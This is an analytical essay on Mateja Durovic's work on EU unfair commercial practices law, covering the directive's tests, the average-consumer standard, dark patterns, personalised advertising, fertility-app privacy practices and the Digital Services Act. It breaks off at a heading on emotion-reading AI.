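# Mateja Durovic on unfair commercial practices law and personalised, algorithmic marketing

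## What does the directive forbid, and what did Durovic's 2016 book argue about it?

Mateja Durovic (in Serbian, Đurović) is a legal scholar who works on consumer law, contract law and new technologies. His doctorate and a 2016 book covered the EU's rules against unfair selling and their effect on contract law. His later articles, some co-authored, are about algorithms and consumer data. He became a full professor at King's College London in 2023 and, according to the European Court of Human Rights' profile *Mateja Đurović*, has been a judge there since September 2024.

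Durovic's work centres on the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or Directive 2005/29/EC. A directive sets a result that EU member states must achieve through their own laws. This one bans unfair conduct by traders towards consumers before, during and after a sale. According to the European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page, it aims to boost consumer confidence and make it easier for businesses, especially small ones, to trade across borders.

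A "commercial practice" is any act, omission or statement by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. An advertisement counts, and so does a company's silence when a customer writes to cancel. Van Boom (2016) notes in *Unfair Commercial Practices* that a single incident can be enough, citing a 2015 ruling of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

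### From the blacklist to the general clause

A court applies the most specific rule first and the most general last. Suppose a carpet shop hangs a banner in its window that reads "Closing down, everything half price."

The court starts with Annex I, a blacklist. In 2005 it had 31 entries, covering 23 misleading practices and 8 aggressive ones, and a trader who does any of these things has broken the law whatever the effect on customers. The list includes falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness, posing as a private seller, telling a customer outright that the salesman's job is at risk unless she buys, and falsely claiming to be about to stop trading. If the carpet shop is not closing, the court doesn't need to apply any further test, and nobody has to show that a customer believed the banner.

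The Court of Justice reads the entries strictly. Van Boom recounts *Purely Creative* (2012), a case about prize draws in which the court held that a trader may not charge a "winner" anything to claim a prize, however small the cost compared with the prize's value. A 2019 amending directive lengthened the list. Durovic (2020), in *Adaptation of Consumer Law to the Digital Age*, describes four additions: undisclosed paid placement in search results, the resale of event tickets that a trader bought with bots, and two practices involving fake or unchecked consumer reviews.

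Suppose instead that the shop really is closing, but it never sold its carpets at the "full" price. The court then considers whether the practice is misleading. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive even though every fact in it is correct. The deception must concern a listed matter, such as the product's main characteristics, the buyer's rights or, as here, the existence of a price advantage. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. That term covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to use a right under the contract.

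Under Article 7, a trader also misleads by leaving out, hiding or obscuring information that the consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. When an advertisement gives the product and its price in a way that enables the consumer to buy (an "invitation to purchase"), the directive lists the information that counts as necessary, including the trader's identity, the price with tax and any delivery charge. A shop with honest discounts could still breach Article 7 by failing to disclose a delivery charge.

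Suppose instead that every label is accurate, but a salesman learns that a flood has just ruined a customer's home and presses her to sign that evening. Articles 8 and 9 cover aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change her decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, with or without physical force. A court must weigh factors including timing, persistence, threatening language, obstacles to leaving a contract, and the exploitation of a known misfortune grave enough to impair judgement. This case is harder than the banner because the court has to decide whether the salesman held any power over the customer and how far the flood had impaired her judgement.

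The last rule is the general clause in Article 5, which covers conduct that none of the earlier rules catches. A practice is unfair under this clause only if it meets two conditions. It must be contrary to professional diligence, which is the standard of skill and care that a consumer may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice and good faith. It must also materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, or be likely to. For that, the practice has to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" and so lead to a purchase that would not otherwise have happened. A shop that pours wine freely for browsing customers and brings out the order forms after the third glass would arguably meet both conditions, even if nobody lies to the customers or pressures them.

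Van Boom calls this clause a safety net. A court that finds a practice misleading or aggressive does not need to go on to Article 5, so it can rule against a trader without any finding about professional diligence. Durovic counts three steps in the sequence because he groups misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices together as "small general clauses" between the blacklist and the large general clause.

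### The average and the vulnerable consumer

Apart from the blacklist, all these tests depend on predicting how the average consumer would react. The directive describes this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and takes social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. The standard comes from the Court's earlier case law, notably *Gut Springenheide* (1998). If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as students, the court considers the average member of that group.

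Judges must use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react. The test is not statistical, and they need no survey. Van Boom finds this unsatisfactory because, he argues, it gives courts and enforcers little reason to investigate how markets really work, and their rulings on what average consumers would do may turn out to be conjecture. His complaint is about ordinary shops and advertisements, before sellers use data to tailor a sales pitch to one person.

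The directive expects less of vulnerable consumers, under fairly narrow conditions. Article 5(3) applies where a practice is likely to distort the behaviour *only* of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable to it because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The trader must also have been reasonably able to foresee this. If the carpet shop prints its delivery charge in small, pale type that most customers can read but customers with failing eyesight cannot, the court judges the label from the position of the average customer with failing eyesight. Someone who is vulnerable for another reason, such as a recent bereavement, does not obviously qualify, although the rules on aggressive practices may help her.

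### Why member states cannot go further

Most older EU consumer laws set a minimum that states could exceed. The directive instead follows maximum harmonisation, which means a state may give consumers neither less protection than the directive nor more. In particular, no state may add its own entries to the blacklist. The Court of Justice confirmed this in a line of cases that began with *VTB-VAB v Total Belgium* in 2009. According to van Boom, some states had to repeal existing protections, such as specific rules on price lists.

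The rule is meant to let a trader run one campaign across the whole EU. Van Boom doubts how well it works, since national courts still have to apply broad clauses case by case and may reach different answers. The rule also has considerable exceptions. States may set stricter rules for financial services and for land and buildings, and since 2019 for unsolicited doorstep visits and sales excursions. More specific EU laws, such as the one on air fares, take priority over the directive. The directive is also meant to leave contract law unaffected.

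### The argument of the book

Under Article 3(2) the directive is "without prejudice to contract law". In particular, it does not affect the rules on how a contract is made, whether it is valid and what it obliges the parties to do. An authority can order the carpet shop to take down its banner and can penalise the shop for displaying it. In 2005, national law determined whether a customer who bought a carpet because of the banner could get out of the contract.

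Durovic argues that this separation is only formal. He first made the case in his doctoral thesis at the European University Institute in Florence, *The impact of the unfair commercial practices directive (2005/29/EC) on contract law* (2014), supervised by the consumer-law scholar Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz. He restated it in a 2015 article, *The Subtle Europeanization of Contract Law*, calling the directive a subtle but powerful instrument. The book, *European Law on Unfair Commercial Practices and Contract Law* (2016), is the published version of the thesis. Its table of contents lists nothing on algorithms or profiling, and his arguments about those appear in later work.

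The book's introduction sets out four ways the directive affects contracts, one of which is through its standard of the average consumer. Consumer contract law lacked a standard for the person it protects and needed one, above all for its rules on information and transparency. Durovic finds a "noticeable tendency" to borrow the directive's standard. This is his most modest claim, and it can be checked against later legislation and judgments.

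Durovic makes a bolder claim about the duty to trade fairly. Consumer contract law had no general duty governing everything a trader does. Durovic concludes that such a duty now governs every phase of a consumer contract, because the directive applies before, during and after a transaction and because commercial practices and contracts are so closely tied. This inference is open to question, since a public authority may be able to punish a trader for unfair conduct during a contract without the consumer gaining any new right under that contract.

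His third route is the duty of information. Before 2005, the EU had scattered such duties across a dozen directives, which left them patchy and overloaded with detail. The rules on misleading omissions created the first single duty that applies to all traders before a contract. Durovic thinks this cured the older shortcomings "to a certain extent". He also says the directive gave a European meaning to the invitation to purchase, which he regards as purely a contract-law concept.

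Remedies are the fourth area, which the directive influenced by leaving a gap. It contained very little on what an individual victim could claim, so victims relied on national contract law, which often served them badly. Some states responded by adapting old contract remedies or creating new ones. Durovic also sees influence in the other direction, with consumers using remedies from EU contract directives as a convenient way to undo the harm from an unfair practice.

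The thesis is broad partly because the book defines contract law as any law that governs the parties' relative rights, duties or liabilities under a consumer contract, whatever label national law gives it. Under that definition, a new right to cancel is a change in contract law even if it appears in a statute on market conduct. The definition is reasonable for comparing many legal systems, but it means that some changes national parliaments chose to make, and the directive did not require, also count as the directive's influence.

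### *Pereničová*

The best test of the thesis is *Jana Pereničová and Vladislav Perenič v SOS financ spol. s r. o* (2012), case C-453/10, which concerned a Slovak loan. A married couple had borrowed 150,000 koruna (€4,969) from a non-bank lender. They were to repay 342,000 koruna, in 32 monthly instalments of 6,000 and a final one of 150,000. The contract gave the annual percentage rate of charge, the standard measure of what credit costs, as 48.63%. The district court in Prešov calculated it at 58.76%, because the lender had left out some charges. If the whole contract was void, the couple would owe only default interest of 9%. The district court asked the Court of Justice whether stating the false rate was an unfair practice and, if so, how that affected the contract.

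The Court of Justice held that understating the rate gives false information about the price, and is misleading if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision. Under the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a judge must consider all the circumstances in which the parties made the contract, including a finding of unfair practice. That finding counts towards a ruling that the terms on cost are unfair, but does not automatically settle the matter. The Court cited Article 3(2) and held that the finding has "no direct effect" on the validity of the contract as a whole. A member state's own law may make the whole of a contract with unfair terms void where that protects the consumer better.

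A case note in the *Common Market Law Review*, *The interaction between consumer protection rules on unfair contract terms* (2013), described this as the Court's first ruling on how the two directives interact. Durovic gives the judgment its own section in the chapter on the duty to trade fairly. *Pereničová* partly supports him, because it confirms that a breach of one body of law is evidence under the other. But that link came from the wording of the 1993 directive, which already required judges to consider all the circumstances, and on the question that mattered most to the couple, the Court applied Article 3(2) as written. The ruling fits the "subtle" influence described in the 2015 article better than the "major impact" claimed in the book's abstract.

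A later case, *Bankia* (2018), fits his argument even less well. It concerned a Spanish mortgage of €166,000. The blog post *National courts are not obliged to review unfair practices* (2018) reports that the Court ruled that national judges need not review unfair commercial practices during mortgage enforcement proceedings. Borrowers facing repossession would benefit most from a link between unfair selling and the contract.

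Public comment on the book was friendly and brief. Eleni Kaprou, then at the University of Nottingham, wrote in the *International Company and Commercial Law Review* that it would be "a valuable addition to the library" of academics and practitioners, a line booksellers now print beside the book. She was praising the book's usefulness, and it is unclear from the line whether she accepted its thesis. In *New book*, a short notice, Smits (2016) noted the directive's broad scope and called its three-step test complicated. The *Common Market Law Review* and the *Journal of European Consumer and Market Law* also reviewed the book.

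### Article 11a

In 2019, the EU legislature filled the gap behind Durovic's fourth route by adding Article 11a to the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* through Directive 2019/2161. Consumers harmed by unfair practices must now have access to "proportionate and effective remedies", including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Member states had to apply the change from May 2022.

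Durovic welcomed it as a huge step forward. The lack of a common remedy had been a big shortcoming, he wrote, because victims had to rely on national doctrines such as fraudulent misrepresentation, and few states had created anything better. He cited a European Commission survey in which 27% of consumers who had encountered unfair practices did nothing about them, often because they expected no satisfactory solution. Someone who buys a fake coronavirus medicine, he said, should be able to annul the purchase and get all her money back.

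Article 11a confirms Durovic's argument that a ban on unfair selling is incomplete while the victim remains bound by the sale. But the legislature had to add the remedy fourteen years after the original directive, which suggests that the influence he described in 2016 had not been enough to provide one across the EU. Article 3(2) also remains in force, unchanged. Durovic himself noticed the oddity and attributed it to member states' reluctance to let the EU harmonise contract law extensively. Member states kept the power to set the conditions and effects of the new remedies, so a customer misled by the carpet shop's banner should have some redress in every member state, though the terms may differ.

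## Can the average consumer still be the yardstick when marketing is personalised?

If a practice is not on the blacklist, a customer can usually claim the remedies in Article 11a only if the trader's conduct was likely to change an average consumer's decision. This imaginary consumer reads labels, notices footnotes and compares prices. In his later work, Durovic asks whether she is still a sensible measure when a seller may know more about a customer's habits than the customer does, and can adapt the offer to those habits.

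### Autonomy and consent

Durovic and Lech (2021), in *A Consumer Law Perspective on the Commercialization of Data*, trace the directive's bans to personal autonomy. They reason that a trader who misleads or pressures consumers into a decision takes away their normal control over their choices. They support this with rulings in which the Court of Justice treated a misleading practice as one that deprives the consumer of an informed choice. On this view, consumers can look after themselves if nobody misleads or pressures them.

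EU data protection law rests on much the same assumption when it relies on consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using someone's data, but Durovic and Lech consider it the broadest and the most often invoked. They argue that large-scale algorithmic profiling has undermined consent, and with it the autonomy that both bodies of law assume.

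Consumers cannot see what happens to their data. A company may collect data for one purpose, merge them with data from elsewhere and use the result for another purpose. By then, the record of what the customer agreed to may be lost. Some sensors that collect data have no screen on which to ask for permission. The technology also keeps changing, so Durovic and Lech think it is unrealistic to expect fully informed consent.

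Even a customer who understood the terms could rarely change them. An insurer or lender can make its data terms a condition of the contract, and someone who needs the insurance or the loan may have to accept them. Durovic and Lech say consent obtained this way is "but an empty shell".

Consumers' own behaviour adds to the problem. In surveys, a large majority of internet users say they are very concerned about their privacy, yet the same people disclose private information freely. Durovic and Lech cite experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people did so for small incentives. This "privacy paradox" is only weak evidence that people don't care about privacy, because those who face take-it-or-leave-it terms may hand over their data out of resignation, although resignation explains the experiments less well.

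The last and most original reason is that an algorithm can use one person's data to make a decision about someone else. In Durovic and Lech's example, A lets a company see her shopping habits and, after some opaque processing, a lender refuses B a loan. Better information would not solve this, because B would still be refused even if A read the whole privacy policy and gladly agreed to it. The directive offers B little help either, since its main tests depend on whether a practice is likely to change a consumer's decision, and the decision that hurts B is the lender's.

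Surprisingly, Durovic and Lech still want to keep consent. They find it hard to think of a better organising concept and point out that consent is built into several areas of EU law. They want consumers to become more aware of how companies use data, and regulators to be vigilant where such awareness is impossible. But awareness gives a borrower no bargaining power over a lender, and it doesn't help B. It would mainly help people who care about privacy but forget about it when a website offers them something.

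Another problem is that most of this evidence is about people agreeing to the use of their data, whereas the directive's average consumer is a measure of how people respond to selling. Someone who clicks "I agree" without reading may still compare carpets carefully. One could connect the two by showing that sellers use the data to persuade people in ways that even a careful shopper cannot resist, or by treating data as a kind of payment, so that the careless click is itself a bad purchase. Three years later, Durovic relied mainly on the second approach.

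### Should every user count as vulnerable?

Durovic (2024), in *How to Protect Consumers in the Digital Era*, writes about online choice architecture, the way a website or app arranges the options users choose from. He is concerned with dark patterns, the designs that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make. He argues that all users of online environments with dark patterns should count as vulnerable consumers, and gives three reasons.

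Durovic thinks that defaults undermine consent. He uses "default" for a pre-selected option, such as a ticked box, and also for terms that the user can neither reject nor negotiate. In both cases, in his view, clicking "I agree" is hardly a choice. Users may also mistake the default for a recommendation, or assume that terms so many others have accepted cannot be very harmful.

He also argues that users cannot follow how and when companies collect their data. An app can keep drawing inferences from the articles they open and the features they use, and can share those inferences with other companies, though users may believe that data collection happens when they sign up.

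Finally, users do not see that they are exchanging their data for the service. A service that charges no money looks free, so people don't compare services by how much data each one takes, as they would compare prices. Companies then have little reason to compete on privacy. Durovic argues, by analogy with money, that people who cannot compare services in the main currency of the online world are vulnerable.

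The conclusion does not quite fit these premises, because only the argument about defaults has much to do with dark patterns. An app with an honest design may also collect data in ways that users cannot follow, and they may not notice that they are exchanging data for the service. If that is enough to make someone vulnerable, nearly everyone online is vulnerable, with or without dark patterns. Durovic also draws the boundary in different places, at one point including any environment where dark patterns can be detected and at another only those that dark patterns dominate. A shop with a single pre-ticked newsletter box might fall within the first version but not the second.

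Durovic presents his proposal as a call for reform, and adopting it would require reform because it does not fit the current Article 5(3). He does not work through that provision's conditions, which are cumulative, as Ondrejová stresses in *Definition of a particularly vulnerable consumer under Directive 2005/29/EC* (2025).

The practice must be likely to distort the behaviour *only* of a clearly identifiable group. An app's users are a definite set of people, but a design that influences all of them does not affect a weaker group in particular.

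The vulnerability must also come from mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) report in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that scholars disagree about whether this list is exhaustive. Every item on it is a trait of the person, whereas Durovic's reasons mostly concern the design of services and the terms on which companies offer them. Credulity comes closest, since he describes users who trust a default because others have accepted it, but to rely on it a court would have to call most of the online public credulous.

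Foreseeability is the easiest condition to meet. Many companies run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to different users and compare the results, so they can predict fairly well how people will react.

If the legislature rewrote Article 5(3) as Durovic wishes, consumers might gain less than the word "vulnerable" suggests. Helberger and colleagues explain that vulnerable status does not give traders extra duties, and that aiming a message at vulnerable people is not in itself unfair, apart from a blacklist entry that protects children. The status only means that a court judges the practice from the perspective of the group's average member. If the group consists of all users, that member is the average user. The reform would help only if courts took this to mean a real user, who skims and clicks, and that would in effect change the average consumer standard itself.

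Durovic and Eleni Kaprou address the average consumer more directly in a chapter of *The New Shapes of Digital Vulnerability in European Private Law*, a 2024 collection whose editors are Crea and De Franceschi. They use "digital asymmetry" to mean the imbalance between traders and consumers online, together with consumers' "embedded vulnerability". One section is headed "The façade of the average consumer", and in another they call for recognition that consumers are vulnerable. They conclude that adapting consumer law to the digital economy will take "more holistic and extensive reform" of the directive.

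### Can a category include everyone?

Goanta (2026), in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, objects to a family of proposals that would recognise vulnerability according to a person's situation. If anyone is vulnerable online, she writes, "that means nobody is vulnerable", because the category no longer distinguishes some consumers from others. She is thinking of children, people with addictions and users with few digital skills, who will always need more protection than others. Focusing on each person's vulnerability could push aside the safeguards that protect such people as groups.

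Helberger and colleagues, who include Durovic's former supervisor Micklitz, have the best answer to this objection. They too believe that most if not all consumers in digital markets are potentially vulnerable, for three reasons. Companies can change an online shop at any time and show different versions to different people. They have a continuing relationship with each customer, which lets them learn more about her. They also hold data from which they can infer what will persuade her.

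Helberger and colleagues draw on earlier work in philosophy to distinguish "dispositional" vulnerability, which is the potential to be harmed, from "occurrent" vulnerability, which is actually coming to harm. Suppose a company holds a "persuasion profile" of a customer, an estimate of the sales tactics most likely to work on her. She is dispositionally vulnerable even if the company has never used the profile. The effect of using it will vary from person to person. One customer may respond to news of what her friends have done and another to a brightly coloured button, while a technically skilled user may be harder to mislead with either.

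Everyone can therefore be vulnerable to different degrees, and the law could protect all users while giving children more protection. The OECD's *Consumer vulnerability in the digital age* (2023) takes this two-level approach. It finds that most, if not all, consumers may increasingly be vulnerable, and it sets out measures both for particular groups and for consumers in general. Goanta's objection is therefore stronger against a single category covering everyone, such as Durovic's, than against a two-level approach.

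Helberger and colleagues also want to shift attention from the consumer to the trader. They argue that if markets make people vulnerable, the law should examine how, and they regard using digital technology to make consumers vulnerable as the epitome of an unfair practice. This approach is more promising than relabelling the consumer, because a court would know what to investigate. But it is hard to apply to profiles that nobody has used, since the directive covers practices likely to change someone's decision.

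Goanta also objects to fitting legal protection to the individual because, if a trader's duties depend on an opaque assessment of each customer, the trader cannot know what the law requires and customers cannot know what protection they have. National courts would probably reach different answers. She also doubts that profiling is accurate enough to justify legal consequences for individuals. She fears that the focus on interfaces distracts from ordinary dishonesty, such as influencers hiding that a company is paying them.

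Her point about accuracy is a good reason not to let an algorithm decide who deserves protection, but a weaker reason to excuse a seller who believed the profile and acted on it.

### One advert and three yardsticks

The directive's standard for practices aimed at a particular group lies between the average consumer and the vulnerable one. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021), in *Neutralizing Online Behavioural Advertising*, call the group's average member the "average targeted consumer" and think courts should use this standard for adverts based on people's online behaviour.

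Suppose a company that runs an investment app wants to sell shares in an overpriced fund. Laux and colleagues cite research linking extroversion in investors to a willingness to pay more for financial assets and to buy more of them when they are overpriced. The company therefore pays an advertising network to show an advert only to people whose online behaviour suggests they are extroverts. The advert shows a cheerful crowd and the slogan "Everyone's in. Are you?" It gives the correct price and links to the full figures.

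The advert may well pass the ordinary average-consumer test, because that consumer would follow the link, see that the fund is expensive and keep her money. Article 5(3) does not protect extroverts either, because extroversion is neither an infirmity nor a matter of age, and it is not the same as credulity. Under the targeted-group standard, the court would consider how the average extrovert in the audience is likely to respond. The app chose these people because it expected them to buy. Laux and colleagues argue that it is not circular to assume that people will show the irrationality for which an advertiser selected them.

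The standard only determines whose reaction counts. The court must still find that the advert was misleading or aggressive, or that it fell short of professional diligence. The claimant must also show that the app was aiming at extroverts, although consumers can rarely find out how an advertiser chose its audience. The directive makes proof a little easier by requiring only that a practice is *likely* to distort decisions, not that it did.

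The standard becomes harder to apply as the audience shrinks. Extroverts are a recognisable group, but an algorithm may group people only because it predicts they will click on the same thing. If it adapts the message to a single person, there is no average member, and the court would have to treat her as a group of one. This raises Goanta's worries about legal certainty again.

### Concentrated advertising markets

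Laux and colleagues would make the targeted-group standard stricter for traders when a few companies dominate the market for placing online adverts. They start from an older view that competition law protects the range of options in the market, while consumer law protects people's ability to choose among them. Behavioural advertising could make these two concerns hard to separate, because if a few intermediaries rely on similar profiles to decide which adverts a person sees, her weaknesses help determine the options presented to her.

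In the example, the extrovert might see exciting, overpriced funds on every site she visits and hardly ever see an advert for a dull, cheap one. Laux and colleagues call the second kind of advert a "non-personalised" outside option, meaning one that does not exploit what an algorithm has inferred about a person's irrationality. They want courts to consider how available such adverts are, and they argue that making them less visible can itself be misleading or aggressive. They compare this with the European Commission's 2017 decision against Google over its shopping service, which found that people tend to click on highly ranked search results whether or not other results would be more relevant.

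This proposal is attractive partly because courts could adopt it by interpreting the current directive. Laux and colleagues also point out that an intermediary counts as a trader if it auctions targeted advertising space and earns money from the targeting, so claims can be brought against intermediaries as well as advertisers.

The drawback is that a court deciding a dispute about one advert would have to assess competition across a large and technical market. The proposal also assumes that behavioural targeting works, which Laux and colleagues acknowledge is an open empirical question. They do not favour banning such advertising outright, and they accept that it can match people with products they want.

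### *Compass Banca*

The Court of Justice has since somewhat softened its position on the ordinary average consumer. *Compass Banca* (2024), case C-646/22, concerned an Italian lender that offered customers a personal loan and unrelated insurance at the same time. Italy's competition authority considered this an aggressive practice. An Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the idea of the average consumer should take account of the limits of human reasoning.

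The Court kept its definition of the average consumer, but added that this definition does not rule out the possibility that cognitive biases impair someone's ability to decide. It also held that offering the two products together is not always aggressive or unfair, so the result depends on how the lender made the offer.

Goanta describes the ruling as a "makeover" that lowered the level of diligence the law expects, and suggests it may be a more practical starting point than personalised vulnerability. That reading is generous, since the definition did not change. The ruling does make it easier to argue that a sales presentation exploits a known bias, which partly answers van Boom's complaint that judges guess how consumers behave. National courts may still be reluctant to hear evidence of such biases. Ondrejová writes that under Czech law, assessing the average consumer is a question of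 law, and so for courts rather than experts to decide.

Policy organisations disagree about whether the yardstick needs more than this. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, argued in 2026 that it needs no fundamental revision. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, wants to redefine it. A study for BEUC (2021) assessed the directive's idea of fairness in light of data mining, behavioural monitoring and nudging, starting from the shortcomings of the average, vulnerable and targeted consumer standards.

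*Compass Banca* narrows this disagreement, because a court can now recognise, without any change to the directive, that average consumers have biases. The remaining disagreement is partly about who must prove what. Under the present definition, someone who challenges an advert has to persuade the court that a bias had an effect in that case. A new definition could assume that consumers have biases and leave the trader to explain why its advert did not exploit them.

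## Do the existing bans reach dark patterns and AI-driven persuasion?

Even if courts adopt a realistic picture of the average consumer, a claimant must still show that a design breaks one of the directive's bans. The directive doesn't mention dark patterns, but Durovic argues in his 2024 article that it can cover most of them, citing Hacker's *Manipulation by algorithms* (2023). In the abstract, he also calls the existing protection inadequate. These views are compatible, because a ban can formally cover a practice but do little to stop it if nobody can prove the necessary facts or if courts disagree about what the words mean. Durovic doesn't put it in quite these terms, but his analysis of the individual articles suggests it.

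### Designs that mislead

Durovic considers the words "overall presentation" in Article 6 fundamental, since many dark patterns contain no statement that could be true or false. Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, gives the example of a countdown timer beside an offer. The website never says the offer will end when the timer reaches zero, but shoppers assume it will. The offer in fact stays open.

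Durovic's own example, a screen with one colourful option and one dull one, is a harder case. The deception must concern a matter listed in Article 6, and a shopper may click the colourful button without believing anything false. Durovic wants a longer list for online sales. Jakubek considers the list very broad already and thinks it can cover pre-selected options and disguised adverts, depending on how a site presents them. A longer list would not help much with the colourful button if it does not deceive shoppers.

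The directive deals better with drip pricing, in which a seller advertises a low price and adds compulsory charges later. A hotel website might offer a room for €80 and add a €15 cleaning charge on the last page. Durovic points to Article 6(1)(d), which covers misleading consumers about the price or how the trader calculates it. A claimant could also rely on Article 7, since an invitation to purchase must give the full price.

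### The fertility apps

Most of Durovic's examples come from Kemp's *Your Body Our Data* (2023). Kemp, a legal scholar at UNSW Sydney, examined the privacy policies, messages and settings of twelve fertility apps popular in Australia.

One of them, Ovia, asked new users whether they wanted personalised adverts. A sentence in ordinary type said that Ovia and its "advertising partners" might use data about the user's health, fertility and pregnancy to personalise adverts. The sentence after it, in bold just above the "Next" button, said that Ovia did not share with advertisers any personal health information the user entered. Durovic calls the two sentences contradictory. Kemp allows that Ovia might share only what it had observed or inferred, not what users had typed in, but she thinks no user could understand the practice from this screen.

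Five of the twelve apps said they did not sell data, or never would. Four of those five said in the fine print that users' data could pass to a buyer as a business asset, so Durovic's figure of one third is correct. My Calendar, for instance, promised never to sell data, but its privacy policy allowed a transfer in a merger or a sale of assets. Durovic adds that the app could later share the data with partners, which goes further than the clause Kemp quotes.

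Another app, Pregnancy+, offered "Gold" and "Silver" memberships whose descriptions differed only in the number of stars. Users had to read more than 1,100 words of a 5,500-word privacy notice to learn that Gold members agreed to more extensive tracking for adverts.

Kemp assessed the apps under Australian law, but they would be fairly strong cases under Articles 6 and 7. The apps reassured or flattered users in large type and put the important facts elsewhere. A court could find this misleading without treating anyone as vulnerable. The examples therefore support Durovic's complaint about weak protection in practice more than his call for a wider category of vulnerable consumers.

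It is legally uncertain whether agreeing to share data counts as a transactional decision. Jakubek notes that the European Commission's 2021 guidance applies the directive to agreements about personal data and treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a transactional decision. But the guidance does not bind courts, and national courts have interpreted the term differently.

### How strong are defaults?

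Durovic also relies on research into defaults, but some of his figures need correcting. Citing a 2003 article by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, he reports that about 90% of people are organ donors in countries where they must opt out, against 10% where they must opt in. National figures of this kind measure consent rather than donation, and an opt-out system counts everyone who has never objected as consenting.

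Johnson and Goldstein's experiment is a better guide to how defaults affect choices. According to Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*, they asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new US state. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. This 40-percentage-point gap is half the one Durovic reports, and the choice was hypothetical.

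He also writes that people are 27% more likely to select a default when they have two options. The figure comes from *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson that combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Columbia Business School's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* also gives this figure. In the meta-analysis, a default shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations on average. By a standard conversion, that would raise the share choosing an option from 50% to about 77%, so the figure makes most sense as 27 percentage points.

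Results also varied widely around the average. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that 98% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies, not chance, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. A court therefore can't assume that a particular pre-ticked box changed anyone's decision. The trader may know whether it did, if it has tested the page with and without the tick.

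### A/B tests and proof of knowledge

Following BEUC, Durovic argues that such A/B tests can help show that a practice is aggressive. Article 9(c) covers exploiting a grave misfortune or circumstance only if the trader "is aware" of it, and the trader may learn of it from the tests. Durovic warns that this knowledge may be difficult to prove.

Suppose a ticket seller offers insurance and tests two buttons for declining it, "No thanks" and "No, I'll risk losing my money". The second wording raises the share of customers who buy insurance from 10% to 15%. The results prove that the seller knew which wording sold more insurance, but not that it knew of any customer's grave misfortune. They are better evidence that the wording changes decisions, which a claimant must show under every test except the blacklist.

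Proof of knowledge also matters less than Durovic's warning suggests. Article 9(c) is only one of several factors a court weighs, and the European Union requires member states to let courts or authorities stop unfair practices without proof of intention or negligence. Jakubek reports that scholars disagree about whether Article 9(c) itself requires intent. The disagreement matters most when an algorithm adapts a trader's page by itself, because the trader may not know which weaknesses it has found.

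A bigger obstacle is that undue influence requires pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted that conduct can be aggressive if it makes consumers uncomfortable and so confuses their thinking, which the button about losing money might do. But in *Compass Banca*, the Court held that creating a bias through framing is not enough for undue influence. If customers must be able to notice the pressure, as some scholars think, Articles 8 and 9 do not cover the best-hidden manipulation. Awkward cancellation procedures are easier to challenge because Article 9(d) specifically mentions obstacles to ending a contract.

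The general clause in Article 5 could catch hidden manipulation. According to the Commission's guidance, professional diligence includes taking appropriate measures to ensure that an interface does not distort consumers' decisions. Some scholars infer a duty of "fairness by design". Others object that this duty would be new and would bring negligence into a directive that does not require fault.

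How hard these practices are to prove depends partly on who brings the case. Article 12 lets authorities and courts require traders to substantiate factual claims, such as "only two rooms left", but internal test results are not such claims. Chronopoulos's *Enforcing Unfair Competition Law Against AI-Driven Dark Patterns* (NUS Law) contrasts Germany, where trader and consumer associations bring most cases, with the UK, where the Competition and Markets Authority has wide investigative powers and its own data unit. Durovic's worry about proof therefore applies more to an association or a single customer than to a well-equipped regulator. Even regulators have made little use of the ban on aggressive practices, which a 2024 Commission review called "largely unexplored through enforcement".

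### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation on online intermediaries, also addresses dark patterns. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions. Durovic notes that it does not cover other intermediaries but thinks this matters little, because the vast majority of dark patterns are on large platforms. That is doubtful, since Article 25 does not cover a shop that sells only its own goods on its own website, and an investigation by the Commission and authorities from 23 member states found dark patterns on over 40% of the e-commerce sites they checked.

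Durovic describes the Digital Services Act as supplementing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, but he doesn't discuss Article 25(2), which exempts practices "covered by" the directive or the GDPR from the Act's ban on manipulative design. If "covered by" the directive includes every commercial practice aimed at consumers, the ban adds almost no protection for consumers. If it includes only practices that the directive forbids, the Act could still prohibit a design that the directive allows, though it is hard to think of one. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because its blue check marks falsely suggested that X had verified users' identities. The Commission did not discuss the overlap with the directive.

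Article 26(3) bans adverts based on profiling only when the profiling uses special categories of personal data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. A platform may still use an adult's shopping history to choose adverts. Durovic makes an important error by leaving out this condition when he quotes the ban on adverts "based on profiling" and calls it a breakthrough. His remark that the Act leaves many forms of micro-targeting unrestricted is closer to the text. He also says the directive is not easily applicable to advertising, although its definition of a commercial practice expressly includes advertising.

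### AI that reads emotions

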